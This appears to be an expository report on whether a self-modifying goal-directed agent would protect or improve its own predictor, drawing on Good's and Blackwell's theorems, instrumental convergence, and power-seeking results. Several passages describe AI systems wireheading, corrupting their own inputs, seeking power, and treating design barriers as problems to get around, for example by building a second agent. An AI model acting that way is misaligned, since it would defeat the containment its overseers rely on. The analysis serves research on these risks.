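# Why a goal-directed agent would protect and improve its own world model, and when it would not

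## The question, and the parts of an agent it concerns

In decision theory and artificial intelligence, an agent is anything that chooses actions in pursuit of goals. Most of the theory assumes that an agent's actions change the world but not the agent's own workings. A self-modifying agent can also change itself, so it could damage the part of itself that predicts the world, or replace accurate predictions with more pleasant ones. The standard argument is that a capable agent would do neither, and would try to improve its predictions, because accurate predictions help with almost any goal. This argument is correct for many agents, but not all.

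Suppose a program runs the gates of a dam above a town. Its goal is to keep the town dry and, as far as possible, the reservoir full. Every evening it forecasts the night's rain, then holds the water back or releases some. It can also edit any file on its computer, including its own code. Tonight it puts the chance of a storm at 60 per cent, and a storm with the gates shut will flood the town. The program could open the gates, or it could open the file where it keeps the forecast and change the 60 to a 1. Why would it not change the forecast?

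The obvious reply is that the edit does not stop the rain. That is true, but anyone who gives this reply is assuming three things about the program: that it wants a dry town, not just a forecast of one; that it can predict what it will do once the forecast is wrong; and that it counts the resulting flood as a loss even though, after the edit, it would not expect one.

### Goals, models and plans

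When this report uses words like "wants" for a machine, readers may take them as metaphor. The legal scholar Salib (2026) allows the same reading in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, because his argument needs only that AI systems act as if they had goals and beliefs. That is enough here too, although Salib argues against the part of the standard argument that concerns improvement.

Theorists write an agent's goals as a *utility function*, which gives every outcome a number, higher for outcomes the agent prefers. For the dam program, let a dry town with a full reservoir score 1, a dry town with a partly drained reservoir 0.8, and a flood 0. Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, score whole histories instead of single outcomes. Their function u gives a number between 0 and 1 to everything the agent has done and observed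 up to a given step, and the total is

Σ γ^(t−1) · u(history before step t),

where γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how strongly the agent prefers utility soon to utility later.

A *terminal goal* is something an agent wants for its own sake. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, calls these "final goals" and imagines a machine whose only final goal is to count the grains of sand on Boracay. An *instrumental goal* is something an agent wants because it helps with something else. In Bostrom's everyday example, people file tax returns to avoid trouble that would interfere with what they care about. The dam program's terminal goal is a dry town, and if the standard argument is right, an accurate forecast is one of its instrumental goals.

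The *world model* is the agent's stored representation of how the world is and how it responds to actions. The dam program's model, for instance, contains the current water level and the fact that rain raises the water behind a closed gate. Everitt and colleagues represent a world model as a function that takes the history so far and a proposed action, and returns a probability for each thing the agent might observe next.

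The *epistemic subsystem*, or *predictor*, is the part of the agent that builds and updates the world model and uses it to make predictions. Its textbook method of updating is *conditionalization*, which sets the agent's new probability for a claim A, after it learns E, to its old probability for A given E, or P_new(A) = P_old(A | E). If the dam program's probability for a storm given a falling barometer was 0.6, then when it sees the barometer fall and learns nothing else, its probability for a storm becomes 0.6.

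Sometimes the predictor has to choose between whole models. *Model-based Utility Functions* (Hibbard, 2011) treats each candidate model as a program q, and the predictor picks the one that maximizes P(h | q) · ρ(q). Here h is the agent's history, P(h | q) is the probability that q would produce it, and ρ(q) is a prior weight that halves with each extra bit of the program's length. Neither factor depends on what the agent would like to be true. In Hibbard's example, a program outputs 1 with probability 0.8 and 0 with probability 0.2, so it gives the observations 1, 0, 1 a probability of 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.128. A program that tosses a fair coin gives them 0.125. The observations slightly favour the first program, but if it were even one bit longer than the second, the predictor would pick the second.

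Liking comes in with the *goal-seeking part*, which some writers call the instrumental level. It uses the predictions to choose actions, and the usual rule is to choose the action a with the highest *expected utility*, the average of the utilities of the action's possible outcomes o, weighted by the agent's probabilities:

EU(a) = Σ P(o | a) · u(o).

If the chance of a storm is 60 per cent, holding the water is worth 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 0 = 0.4. Releasing some is worth 0.8 whatever the weather, so the program opens the gates.

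This division of labour is partly a convenience. In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) discuss a design in which the epistemic and instrumental subsystems are separate agents with their own goals, and they call it "not particularly realistic". But they also find it hard to rule out subsystems that work against each other, which is reason enough to name the two separately.

*Self-modification* is an action by which an agent changes its own code, memory, beliefs or hardware. Demski and Garrabrant use two characters to explain why this is possible. Alexei plays a video game from outside the screen, so nothing he does in the game can alter his brain. Emmy is part of the environment she acts on and is made of the same stuff, so she can change her own parts, and she has to work out how to be sure that a change will help. An agent can change itself without special access to its code,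 as in Everitt and colleagues' example of a Mars rover that runs into a rock and damages its computer.

Ordinary learning does not count as self-modification. A program that raises its forecast because the barometer fell is just running its predictor. Everitt and colleagues similarly note that an agent's behaviour can change with experience while its *policy*, the rule that maps each history to an action, stays the same. Changing the 60 to a 1 does count, because the goal-seeking part chooses the change and no evidence supports it.

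### Four things an agent could do to its predictor

The dam program could improve its world model by rewriting its rainfall routine so that it forecasts more accurately or learns more from each season's errors. Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, points out that an agent that learns faster performs better for the whole of its future. The harm from a botched change would last just as long, so he expects agents to study themselves closely before changing anything.

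The agent could degrade its world model, making it less accurate without aiming for any particular false belief. Bostrom mentions a biological example, the sea squirt larva, which swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently, and then digests part of its own brain. One form of degradation is *garbling*, which means adding noise to a source of information, where the noise does not depend on the facts the source reports. If the dam program adds the roll of a die to each rainfall forecast before its goal-seeking part reads it, the forecasts still carry some information about the rain, but less than before.

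The program could plant a false belief, as in the edit from 60 to 1, and leave the rest of the predictor intact. It would then keep conditionalizing from a bad starting point, and enough evidence might correct the error. If the program had written 0 instead, no barometer reading could correct it, because conditionalization never raises a probability of zero.

Finally, the agent could leave the predictor alone and corrupt its inputs, for example by replacing the water gauge's readings with a low constant. Hibbard describes a formal version due to Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau, the *delusion box*. This is a function d, set by the agent as part of its action, that changes each observation o from the world into d(o) before the agent receives it. However, false inputs need not produce false beliefs. When Hibbard watches a film, he sees many things that aren't real, but he knows it is a film, and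 his beliefs about the real world don't change. A predictor with a record of the tampering could likewise disregard the gauge. It would then have less information about the water without being wrong about it.

A related concept is *wireheading*, which means getting a good reading on a reward or success signal without bringing about what the signal's designers meant it to measure. The name comes from experiments in which rats neglected food to activate a wire in their brains' pleasure centres. Everitt and colleagues distinguish wireheading from self-modification, since an agent can tamper with the evidence or reward it receives without changing its own code.

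### By incentive, by design, by training

People who call a predictor "protected" may mean different things. *Protection by incentive* means the agent could damage its predictor but prefers not to. *Protection by design* means the agent cannot reach it, as when engineers put the forecasting code on a separate machine that takes no commands from the gate controller. *Protection by training* means the learning process keeps correcting it.

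Demski's essay *The Credit Assignment Problem* explains why prediction is well suited to correction by training. After each forecast, the learner sees what happened and so knows which way to adjust, whereas a learner choosing actions never sees what the other actions would have led to. Damage to the predictor therefore tends to show up as prediction error, which training works to reduce. But training fits the predictor to whatever observations arrive, so if the agent has corrupted the inputs, the predictor will learn to predict the corrupted inputs.

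Design has a weakness of another kind. Omohundro argues that a capable system with a reason to get past a barrier will treat the barrier as one more problem to solve, perhaps by building a second agent to do what it cannot do itself. A wall is most dependable around an agent that has no wish to climb it. (Demski and the researcher Steven Byrnes have disputed whether an agent needs one at all.)

The central claim is about incentive. The standard argument addresses what the dam program would do if it could write to its forecast file. If the program lacks write access, an observer cannot infer the answer from an intact forecast.

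### The argument, step by step

Omohundro and Bostrom gave the argument its usual form, within a wider account of what agents with very different goals would all pursue. Its steps are these:

1. The agent has goals about the world.
2. It foresees the effects of changing itself.
3. It judges those effects by its present goals.
4. Better prediction leads to better choices by those goals.
5. So the agent keeps its predictor intact, and improves it where it can.

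If the dam program changes the 60 to a 1, it will afterwards value holding the water at 0.99 and releasing it at 0.8, so it will keep the gates shut. But when it decides whether to make the edit, it still has the original forecast, under which keeping the gates shut is worth only 0.4. The program doesn't make the edit because doing so would lower the expected value from 0.8 to 0.4.

Premise 1 requires that the agent's goals concern the world, and a small difference in how a goal is worded can determine whether it does. Omohundro's example is a chess robot with an internal register that counts its wins. If its goal is to make the number in the register as large as possible, it can stop playing and increment the number directly, but a false count doesn't help it if its goal is to win games.

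Support for foresight and for judging by present goals comes from work on a related problem, whether an agent would rewrite its own goals. Everitt and colleagues imagine a chess program that finds a bug through which it can replace its utility function with one that always returns 1. The swap is perfect by the new function but a bad move by the old one, because the program would no longer try to win. They conclude that an agent will preserve its goals if it anticipates the effects of self-modification and judges the future by its current utility function. Their model never alters the agent's beliefs, though, so it can represent a broken predictor only as a change in later behaviour. Extending the result to predictors still requires showing that worse prediction is a loss, which premise 4 addresses.

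Bostrom hedges that premise, saying that gains in rationality and intelligence "tend to" improve an agent's decisions. Many accurate beliefs make no difference to anything the agent is doing now. *Embedded Epistemic Instrumentalism* (Willoughby 2022) argues that an agent still has a practical reason to have such beliefs, because they might help in the future and the burden of having them is typically small. This argument supports protecting a world model better than it supports improving one. Keeping a working predictor usually takes few resources, while improving one takes time, effort and storage, and Bostrom grants that an agent with reliable expert advice at hand may have little need for knowledge of its own.

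The argument can fail at any of its four premises:

- Premise 1 (goals about the world) fails for an agent whose goal is a high reading, a comfortable belief or, in Bostrom's example, to be stupid.
- Premise 2 (foresight) fails for an agent that does not connect an edit now with its own choices later, and may wreck its predictor out of indifference.
- Premise 3 (judging by present goals) fails for an agent that scores the future by whatever goals it will have after the change.
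- Premise 4 (better prediction, better choices) fails where knowledge costs more than it returns, or where ignorance pays, as it can when others are able to see what the agent knows and act on it.

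## Why free information does not lower expected utility

The standard argument depends on the claim that better prediction leads to better choices. This claim is a theorem in one simple case, where the agent learns something true for free before choosing. The statistician I. J. Good published a proof in "On the Principle of Total Evidence" (1967).

Good was answering a puzzle that *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) traces to the philosopher A. J. Ayer. Ayer described a bet on a horse named Eclipse, which has one probability of winning given that the champion jockey will ride it, and another given everything the gambler knows about the race, including the jockey. If a probability is a logical relation between a statement and a body of evidence, as some philosophers held, both figures are correct, and it is hard to explain why the gambler should use the second. Good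 answered that a gambler who uses more evidence can expect to do at least as well, and often better.

### States, actions and evidence

Good's proof uses the decision theory that Leonard Savage set out in 1954. A *state* is one possible combination of all the facts that the agent is uncertain about and that matter to its choice. The agent gives each state s a probability P(s). The state and the agent's action together determine the outcome, and u(a, s) is the utility of doing a in state s.

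The *evidence partition* is the set of things the agent might learn. Neth, in *Rational Aversion to Information*, compares it to a question, such as whether it is sunny or rainy outside. Each possible answer E is true in some of the states, and exactly one answer is true in each state. Suppose the dam program can read a gauge before it sets the gates. A state then specifies both whether a storm comes and what the gauge shows, and the partition groups together the states with the same gauge reading.

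### The proof

An agent that acts now picks the action with the highest expected utility, so acting now is worth

V_now = max_a Σ_s P(s) · u(a, s).

An agent that learns first will find out which E is true, conditionalize on it, and pick the best action by its new probabilities. It does not yet know which E it will learn, so it weights each case by its probability:

V_learn = Σ_E P(E) · max_a Σ_s P(s | E) · u(a, s).

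Good's theorem is that V_learn is at least as great as V_now.

To prove it, first move P(E) inside the maximum. This is legitimate because multiplying every action's score by the same positive number leaves the best action the same. The product P(E) · P(s | E) equals P(s) if s falls under E, and 0 if it does not. So

V_learn = Σ_E max_a Σ_(s in E) P(s) · u(a, s).

Next, group the states in V_now by the answer they fall under:

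V_now = max_a Σ_E Σ_(s in E) P(s) · u(a, s).

Skyrms points out in *The Value of Knowledge* that the two values now differ only in the order of two operations. We get V_learn by choosing the best action for each E and then summing, and V_now by summing first and then choosing a single action, a*. After the agent learns E, a* is still available, so the best action given E scores at least as well as a* over the states in E. This holds for every E, so the sum of these best scores, V_learn, is at least the total for a*, which is V_now.

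*Don’t Look Now*, by Ahmed and Salow, compares an agent that waits for evidence to a government that can choose a different tax regime for each of the fifty US states. That government will do at least as well, by its own measure, as one that has to choose a single regime for all of them, because it could always choose the same one fifty times. Likewise, the agent can do the same thing whatever it learns.

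The inequality is strict unless a single action is best whatever the agent learns. Information therefore has value, in this sense, only if it might change what the agent does. The dam program prefers to hold the water only if its probability for a storm is below 0.2, since holding is then worth more than the 0.8 it gets from releasing. Suppose a message from upstream would move its probability from 0.6 to either 0.5 or 0.7. The program would release the water either way, so the message, though evidence about the weather, is worth nothing to it tonight.

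The theorem concerns expected utility, so true information can still lead to a worse result. Pettigrew (2024), in *The value of information and the epistemology of inquiry*, gives an example in which the weather is equally likely to be sunny, windy or rainy. Staying indoors is worth 8. Going out is worth 14 in sun, 6 in wind and 1 in rain, an average of 7, so the agent plans to stay in. Then it learns that there is no rain. Going out is now worth 10 on average, so it goes out, and if the day is windy it gets 6 instead of 8. Finding out whether it was raining was still a good idea beforehand. The agent had a two-thirds chance of learning that it was dry and expecting 10, and a one-third chance of staying in and getting 8, for an average of about 9.3, compared with 8 if it stayed in without finding out.

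### Ramsey's curve

Others proved this before Good. Savage proved a version in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954), and the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson published a related argument about repeated bets in 1931. Frank Ramsey, a Cambridge philosopher who died in 1930, left a proof in two manuscript pages that were published decades later as *Weight or the Value of Knowledge* (Ramsey, 1990).

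Ramsey's method also shows how much a piece of information is worth. He considers the best expected utility an agent can get as a function of its probability for some unknown fact. For the dam program, let p be the probability of a storm. Holding the water has an expected utility of 1 − p and releasing some has 0.8, so the best the program can get is the larger of the two. This falls from 1 to 0.8 as p rises from 0 to 0.2, then stays level. The curve is convex, meaning that a straight line joining any two points on it never runs below the curve.

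Suppose a perfect forecast is available when p is 0.6. With probability 0.4 the program will learn that no storm is coming and get 1, and with probability 0.6 it will learn that one is coming and get 0.8. The average is 0.88, which is the height at p = 0.6 of the line joining the two ends of the curve. The curve is at 0.8 there, so the forecast is worth the difference, 0.08. For an imperfect forecast, the line joins two points closer together, and the gap is usually smaller.

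Ramsey concludes that the gain is positive unless the evidence is irrelevant to the unknown fact. This is stronger than Good's result, under which even relevant evidence can be worthless, as the message from upstream was. The results differ because Ramsey's agent controls continuous quantities, like a gate that opens by degrees, and under his assumptions its best setting shifts slightly with every change in probability. The dam program has only two settings, so a slightly better forecast will often not change which one it chooses.

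### A bet on two horses

Neth illustrates the theorem with a race between horses A and B. The agent can bet on A, bet on B, or keep its money. A winning bet gains $1 and a losing bet costs $2, and the agent cares only about money. It thinks the horses are equally likely to win, so a bet on either is worth

1/2 × 1 + 1/2 × (−2) = −1/2.

Keeping its money is worth 0, so that is the agent's best choice for now.

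But before choosing, the agent can listen to an accurate weather report. Rain and sun are equally likely, A has a 3/4 chance of winning in rain, and B has a 3/4 chance in sun. If the report forecasts rain, a bet on A is worth

3/4 × 1 + 1/4 × (−2) = 1/4.

If the report forecasts sun, a bet on B is also worth 1/4. So the best choice is worth 0 without the report and 1/4 with it, even though the agent will still lose one bet in four. The inequality is strict because keeping the money was the best choice before the report but is not the best choice after either forecast.

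### Sabotaging the report

An agent that damages its own predictor is tampering with something like the weather report. To see what this costs, suppose that something inverts the report with probability e, so that "rain" becomes "sun" and "sun" becomes "rain". (The sabotage and its arithmetic are an addition to Neth's example.)

If the agent bets on the horse that the report favours, its chance of winning is now 3/4 × (1 − e) + 1/4 × e, which simplifies to 3/4 − e/2. A bet with a chance w of winning is worth w − 2(1 − w), or 3w − 2. So following the report is worth

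3 × (3/4 − e/2) − 2 = 1/4 − 1.5e.

This reaches 0 at e = 1/6.

An agent that knows e will not bet when e is between 1/6 and 5/6, so the report is worth nothing to it in that range. If e is above 5/6, the report is wrong so often that the agent can profit by betting against it, which is worth 1.5e − 5/4. The value of the report to this agent is therefore the largest of 0, 1/4 − 1.5e and 1.5e − 5/4. An agent that does not know about the sabotage will follow the report every time, so it gets 1/4 − 1.5e even when that is negative.

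| Chance of inversion, e | Average result if the agent knows e | Average result if it trusts the report |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $0.25 | $0.25 |
| 1/10 | $0.10 | $0.10 |
| 1/6 | $0 | $0 |
| 1/2 | $0 | −$0.50 |
| 1 | $0.25 | −$1.25 |

An agent that knows e has an expected payoff of at least 0, because it can always ignore the report. It needs an accurate estimate of how reliable the source is, but the source itself doesn't have to be reliable. The trusting agent could also keep its money, but it sees no reason to, because it believes each bet is worth 25 cents whatever e is.

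The last row shows that the trusting agent loses because it misreads the report, not because it lacks information. A report that is always inverted carries exactly as much information as it did before the sabotage. An agent that knows about the inversion reads "sun" as "rain" and wins as often as before, while the trusting agent takes the report at face value and bets wrongly three times in four.

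For the same reason, a false belief that the agent does not notice can do more harm than noise that it knows about. A dam program that knows its forecast is scrambled can still open the gates, but it will not open them if it has changed the 60 to a 1 and forgotten doing so.

This does not contradict Good's theorem, which guarantees only that free information looks worth having by the agent's own probabilities before the agent receives it. The trusting agent expects to gain from listening, but it can still lose if it is wrong about the source.

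### Blackwell's theorem and "any goal"

Good's theorem compares having a source of information with having none, but an agent that might degrade or improve its predictor has to compare two sources. Pettigrew credits Hosiasson with showing that, if neither source is ever wrong, one that always narrows the possibilities at least as far as the other is worth at least as much. David Blackwell extended the comparison to noisy sources.

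Describe a source by the probability σ(x | s) that it gives signal x in state s. A second source, τ, is a garbling of the first if there is some K for which

τ(y | s) = Σ_x K(y | x) · σ(x | s).

Here K(y | x) is the probability that the noise turns signal x into signal y. It must not depend on the state, because otherwise the noise could add information about the state. In the horse race, K reverses the report with probability e.

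Blackwell's theorem is that one information source is at least as good as another for every utility function exactly when the second is a garbling of the first. *The Theorems of Dr. David Blackwell and Their Contributions to Artificial Intelligence* (2026) states this for every Bayesian decision-maker, with any prior probabilities and any loss function. It adds a third equivalent condition, that an agent with the first source can carry out every strategy it could carry out with the second.

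This third condition makes one half of the theorem easy to see. An agent with the clean source can imitate any agent with the garbled one. It can add the noise to each clean signal itself, by rolling dice, and then act as the other agent would. In every state, it will then take each action with the same probability as the other agent, so having the clean source cannot be worse, whatever the agent wants.

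The other half is harder to prove. If the second source is not a garbling of the first, an agent would do better with the second in at least one decision problem. Blackwell (1951), in *Comparison of Experiments*, proved this only for problems with two states and left the general case open. Sherman and Stein then proved it for sources with finitely many signals. Blackwell (1953), in *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments*, gave a new proof without that restriction.

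The standard argument applies to any goal because the definition of garbling does not involve utility, so the ranking is the same for every utility function. Whether a program's goal is to flood the town or to keep it dry, a rain forecast garbled with dice rolls is worth no more to it than the clean forecast.

The theorem does not rank every pair of sources. Suppose the dam program could replace its rain gauge with a wind gauge, or rewrite its forecasting routine so that it predicts storms better and droughts worse. In general, neither the old source nor the new one will be a garbling of the other, so the theorem implies that the old source is better for some goals and the new one for others. Pure damage never helps with any goal and pure improvement never hurts, but a change that trades one kind of accuracy for another could help or hurt, depending on the goal. Many real changes to a predictor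 are trades of this sort, since memory used for one kind of forecast is not available for another.

### What the theorems take for granted

Good's theorem has four conditions that matter for self-modifying agents, and the step from Blackwell's ranking to an agent's choice needs them too:

- **Learning is free.** It uses up no money, time or opportunity that the agent cares about, and the same actions are available afterwards.
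- **The agent is certain how it will respond.** It gives probability 1 to conditionalizing on what it learns and then choosing the best action by its new probabilities.
- **Learning leaves the states alone.** Finding out does not change any fact on which the success of the agent's actions depends.
- **Utilities are fixed and depend only on outcomes.** Learning does not change what the agent wants, and the agent places no value on having one belief or signal instead of another.

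The first condition excludes many cases. Ahmed and Salow note, for example, that Good's advice does not require anyone to read everything on a subject before writing about it.

Neth stresses that the condition about certainty concerns what the agent expects itself to do, which may differ from what it will do. An agent that always conditionalizes perfectly still fails the condition if it gives even a small probability to a lapse. Neth thinks a reasonable agent should allow for lapses, since any physical agent can malfunction. Skyrms illustrates the condition with a prisoner who expects his captor to put a worm in his brain that will make him update on the opposite of whatever he learns.

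Skyrms illustrates the third condition with a scene from an Abbott and Costello film, in which Costello makes sure that a match is dry by lighting it. Savage's theory also assumes that the agent's choice of action is not evidence about the state. Without that assumption, Good's theorem can fail.

Good's result also assumes that the agent has a single precise probability for each state and maximizes expected utility, and that what it learns is true and belongs to a partition. Theorists have relaxed some of these assumptions. *The Total Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics* (Graves 1989) extends the result to evidence that leaves the agent less than certain, such as a glimpse of a gauge in bad light. This matters for predictors because they usually output a probability, such as a 60 per cent chance of a storm.

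### From a weather report to one's own predictor

Good's and Blackwell's theorems are about information sources outside the agent. The standard argument applies them to the agent's own predictor by treating it as a source whose signals the goal-seeking part reads. Switching off the predictor is then like refusing a free weather report every night from now on, and adding noise to its signals is garbling in Blackwell's sense.

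One objection to Good's note was that it justified only gathering new evidence, while Ayer had asked why we should use the evidence we already have. According to Torsell, Good replied that the evidence we already have is a kind of record, and that consulting a record is itself an observation. If consulting it uses almost no resources, the theorem applies. A forecast file is also a record, so the dam program could treat reading its own file as an observation.

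The gambler can use probabilities that do not come from the weather report to judge how far to trust it, but an agent relies at least partly on its predictor to judge that same predictor. If the predictor breaks, the agent may lose the ability to notice, which would leave it in the position of the trusting gambler.

Skyrms supplies a condition under which the step from report to predictor is sound. Let q be any claim about the world, and let p* be a set of probabilities that the agent might end up with after some change in its beliefs. The condition, which he calls M, is that

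P(q | the agent's new probabilities will be p*) = p*(q).

If the agent supposes that it will later give a storm a probability of 0.9, it should give a storm a probability of 0.9 on that supposition. An agent that meets this condition regards the coming change in its probabilities as learning. Skyrms shows that Good's theorem then holds whatever causes the change, provided that the agent will still choose the best action by its new probabilities. The agent only needs to trust its predictor's future output in this way, and does not need to know how the predictor works.

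The dam program can meet the condition for an ordinary update to its forecast, but not for the edit from 60 to 1. If the file contains a 1 because the program put it there, the chance of a storm is still 60 per cent by the program's own estimate. The edited forecast therefore gives the program no information about the storm, so Good's theorem gives it no reason to make the edit.

However, condition M describes the agent's opinion of its predictor, and that opinion may be wrong. An agent could trust a broken predictor and have the same reason to protect it as if it worked. It could also see little point in keeping a predictor that works well, because it distrusts it.

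The agent must also expect its later self to use the predictions for the same ends. As Neth notes, Good pointed out in 1974 that his argument does not work for deciding whether someone else should learn more before choosing, because the other person may want different things or draw different conclusions from the same evidence. The argument fails for the same reason when an agent expects a modification to change its goals or its way of updating.

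## How many goals the argument covers

Good's and Blackwell's theorems hold for every utility function that depends only on outcomes. But an agent that would gain from better predictions may still have a better use for its time, and for some goals better predictions bring no gain. The theorems therefore don't show that almost any agent will protect and improve its predictor.

### Omohundro's and Bostrom's arguments

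In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2008) argues that goal-seeking systems of any design will have "drives" to model their own operation and to improve themselves. He uses "drive" to mean a tendency that will be present unless something explicitly counteracts it.

His case for self-improvement rests on the point mentioned earlier, that faster learning helps an agent for the whole of its future. Suppose an improvement adds g to the utility of every night's decision, starting tonight, and the agent discounts each further night by γ. The improvement is then worth

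g + γg + γ²g + … = g / (1 − γ),

which is a hundred times the nightly gain if γ is 0.99.

In his AGI-08 talk, Omohundro adds that others can exploit an agent with incoherent probabilities, because it will accept a set of bets that together lose money whatever happens. Market competition and natural selection put pressure only on weaknesses that are being exploited now. But he argues that a system that can inspect its own code would look for every weakness that anyone might exploit, and would have an incentive to remove them all if doing so did not take too many resources.

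Most later writers discuss the general claim in the form Bostrom gave it, the *instrumental convergence thesis*. The thesis is that some things would raise an agent's chances of success across a wide range of final goals and situations, so many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. His list includes survival, keeping one's final goals, better technology, resources and cognitive enhancement (gains in rationality and intelligence). He expects agents to value many kinds of information for similar reasons.

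Bostrom qualifies his claim about cognitive enhancement at length. He does not think the threat of being exploited through bets gives agents a strong general reason to make their beliefs coherent. An agent that does not expect to meet clever bookies, or that refuses to bet, loses little by having some incoherent beliefs and saves the effort of fixing them. More generally, an agent that does not value understanding for its own sake has no reason to seek cognitive enhancements that do not help it achieve its goals.

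Which abilities are useful depends on the agent's goals and situation. Two of the reasons Bostrom gives for why an agent might not want to know more are the drawbacks of knowledge and the availability of expert advice, mentioned earlier. An agent may even have a final goal of not knowing certain facts.

Other agents can also make knowledge a liability. Bostrom mentions strategic commitments, signalling, and cases where others have preferences about what the agent knows. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (2020) gives a similar exception for rationality, since others may treat an agent worse because they know it is rational. In a note, Bostrom adds that the formal result that information never has negative value assumes that knowledge has no value for its own sake and that agents cannot see into each other's minds. Both assumptions are often false.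 He thinks all these reasons to avoid knowledge often apply to human beings.

He is most confident that a rational agent would place a very high value on cognitive enhancement in one special case, where the agent has fairly unbounded goals and is in a position to become the first superintelligence and shape the future as it prefers.

### What information is worth, and what an agent will pay for it

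A theorem shows that, under Good's conditions, free information harms no goal that is purely about the world. People often confuse this with the claim that most agents will spend resources to improve their predictors. No theorem establishes the second claim, because whether an agent will do so depends on how many resources the improvement takes, how long the agent will use it, and how much the facts affect its decisions.

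In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow applies the same distinction to Bostrom's thesis. He would benefit from being a billionaire, but he is not at all likely to try to become one, because he values the time it would take more than the money, and he might fail. He warns that "will be incentivised" hides this difference, since it can mean either that an agent would benefit from having something or that it would be rational for the agent to pursue it.

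Suppose the dam program could upgrade to a perfect forecast by giving up 1 unit of utility once, which is the difference between its best night and a flood. The upgrade's value each night depends on how likely storms are, as worked out earlier with Ramsey's curve.

| Chance of a storm each night | Value of a perfect forecast per night | Nights needed to repay a cost of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.04 | 25 |
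| 20% | 0.16 | 7 |
| 60% | 0.08 | 13 |
| 95% | 0.01 | 100 |

The forecast is worth most at 20 per cent, where holding the water and releasing some are about equally good by the program's goal. At 95 per cent the program releases water almost regardless of the forecast, which helps only on the rare dry night. If the operators plan to replace the program in ten days, the upgrade is worth buying at 20 per cent but not in the other three cases. Discounting can also make the upgrade not worth buying. At 60 per cent the upgrade is worth 0.08 / (1 − γ) in total, which exceeds its cost only if γ is above 0.92.

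Some people have replied to Gallow that enhancement will have only small downsides for a superintelligent agent. He answers that a downside is something the agent does not want, so anyone who assumes the downsides are small is assuming something about the agent's desires. His point is fair, but it applies mainly to improving a predictor, since keeping a working one usually has little downside.

An agent must also recognize what would help it, and Bostrom expects more intelligent agents to be better at this. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) argues that inferring how a particular agent behaves from what would promote most goals requires assumptions about the agent's learning capacities and training environment. Sharadin points out in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* that Bostrom's argument also needs an account of what it is to promote a goal.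 Good's theorem already contains one, on which learning promotes a goal if it raises the expected utility of the agent's best choice.

### The theorems about power

Most formal work on instrumental convergence concerns power, roughly the ability to bring about a wide range of outcomes. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) counts information and cognitive enhancement as forms of power. If this is right, a proof that most goals favour power might also show that most goals favour having a good predictor. The two best-known formal models do not show this, because their agents have nothing to learn.

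Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016), in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, imagine an agent in a universe divided into regions. Resources let the agent take actions it otherwise could not, and its utility is the sum of the values it gives to the final state of each region. Suppose the agent does not care what happens in one region, but resources from there would let it do better elsewhere than it could without them. Then every optimal strategy takes resources from that region. This remains true if the agent cares about the region a little, as long as the gain elsewhere is greater than any difference the region's own final state could make to its utility.

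In the simplest example, each region is a row of bits, and the agent wants as many 1s as possible in the regions it cares about. Burning a bit yields one unit of energy, which the agent can use to turn a 0 into a 1. If there are enough 0s elsewhere, the agent burns every bit in the region it does not care about, or all but one.

The model's results hold for any utility function of the right form, so they don't depend on how common different goals are. But Benson-Tilsen and Soares acknowledge that an agent that maximizes expected utility in their universe would have to be more or less omniscient. Such an agent would have no use for a better predictor. They add that the model can represent improvements in intelligence only crudely, for example by letting an agent with certain resources act more often. They suggest that a model of limited agents might reveal incentives to acquire computing power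 and become more rational.

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) makes a claim about most goals. It uses *Markov decision processes*, in which an agent moves among a finite set of states, each action leads to new states with fixed probabilities, and a reward function gives every state a number. Suppose an agent that wants the highest long-run average reward can go left to a single final state, or right to a choice of two. Three different rewards can be assigned to the three final states in six ways, and in four of them the highest reward is on the right. So even without knowing the agent's goal, we know that going right is optimal for most of these reward functions.

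Their theorems extend this counting to larger environments. A reward function's *permutations* are the functions made by moving its rewards around among the states. If the options on the right contain a copy of the options on the left, then, under some further conditions, at least as many permutations of any reward function favour going right as favour going left. Turner and colleagues measure a state's power by how well an optimal agent can do from there, averaged over many reward functions. If each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1, a dead end has a power of 1/2. A state where the agent can stay, or move to one other state and stay there, has a power of 2/3, the average of the higher of two such numbers.

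"Most" means most permutations, each counted equally. Turner and colleagues grant that some permutations may be more likely than others in practice, since designers usually try to specify a good reward function. Their theorems cover only optimal policies in environments where the agent always sees what state it is in. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) extends the results beyond optimal policies to any decision-making process that can be redirected towards different outcomes by changing its parameters. But none of these results compares an agent that knows more with one that knows less.

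### Goals chosen at random

Tarsney does make that comparison. He represents an agent's situation as a tree of choices and chance events that ends in outcomes. Each strategy produces a *lottery*, a probability for each outcome. One position gives an agent more power than another if it makes all the same lotteries available and some others.

He represents ignorance about the agent's goals by a random utility function that meets three conditions. Swapping utilities between outcomes does not change how likely the function is, no region of possible utility functions has probability zero, and the agent is almost certain not to value all outcomes equally. He proves that an agent with such a goal is more likely than not to choose the more powerful of two positions. It is almost certain to do so if the more powerful position lets it take any lottery available in the other and shift a little probability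 towards any outcome it likes better.

An agent that gets free information can still ignore it, so it keeps every lottery it had before. Without a forecast, the dam program can hold the water or release some. A forecast adds two more plans. The program can hold the water only when the forecast is for dry weather, which suits a program whose goal is a full reservoir and a dry town, or only when the forecast is for a storm, which suits a program whose goal is a flood. Tarsney applies the same reasoning to cognitive improvements that let an agent learn more from the evidence it already has.

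Tarsney concedes that real choices rarely meet his conditions. Most actions close off some possibilities and open others, and getting information almost always takes some resources. He proves that neither power nor any other convergent goal can rank every pair of options. For example, a change to the world model that trades one kind of accuracy for another may give the agent some new lotteries and take others away. He therefore thinks that instrumental convergence is real but may not predict much about what agents do, except when they have a good chance at absolute or nearly absolute power.

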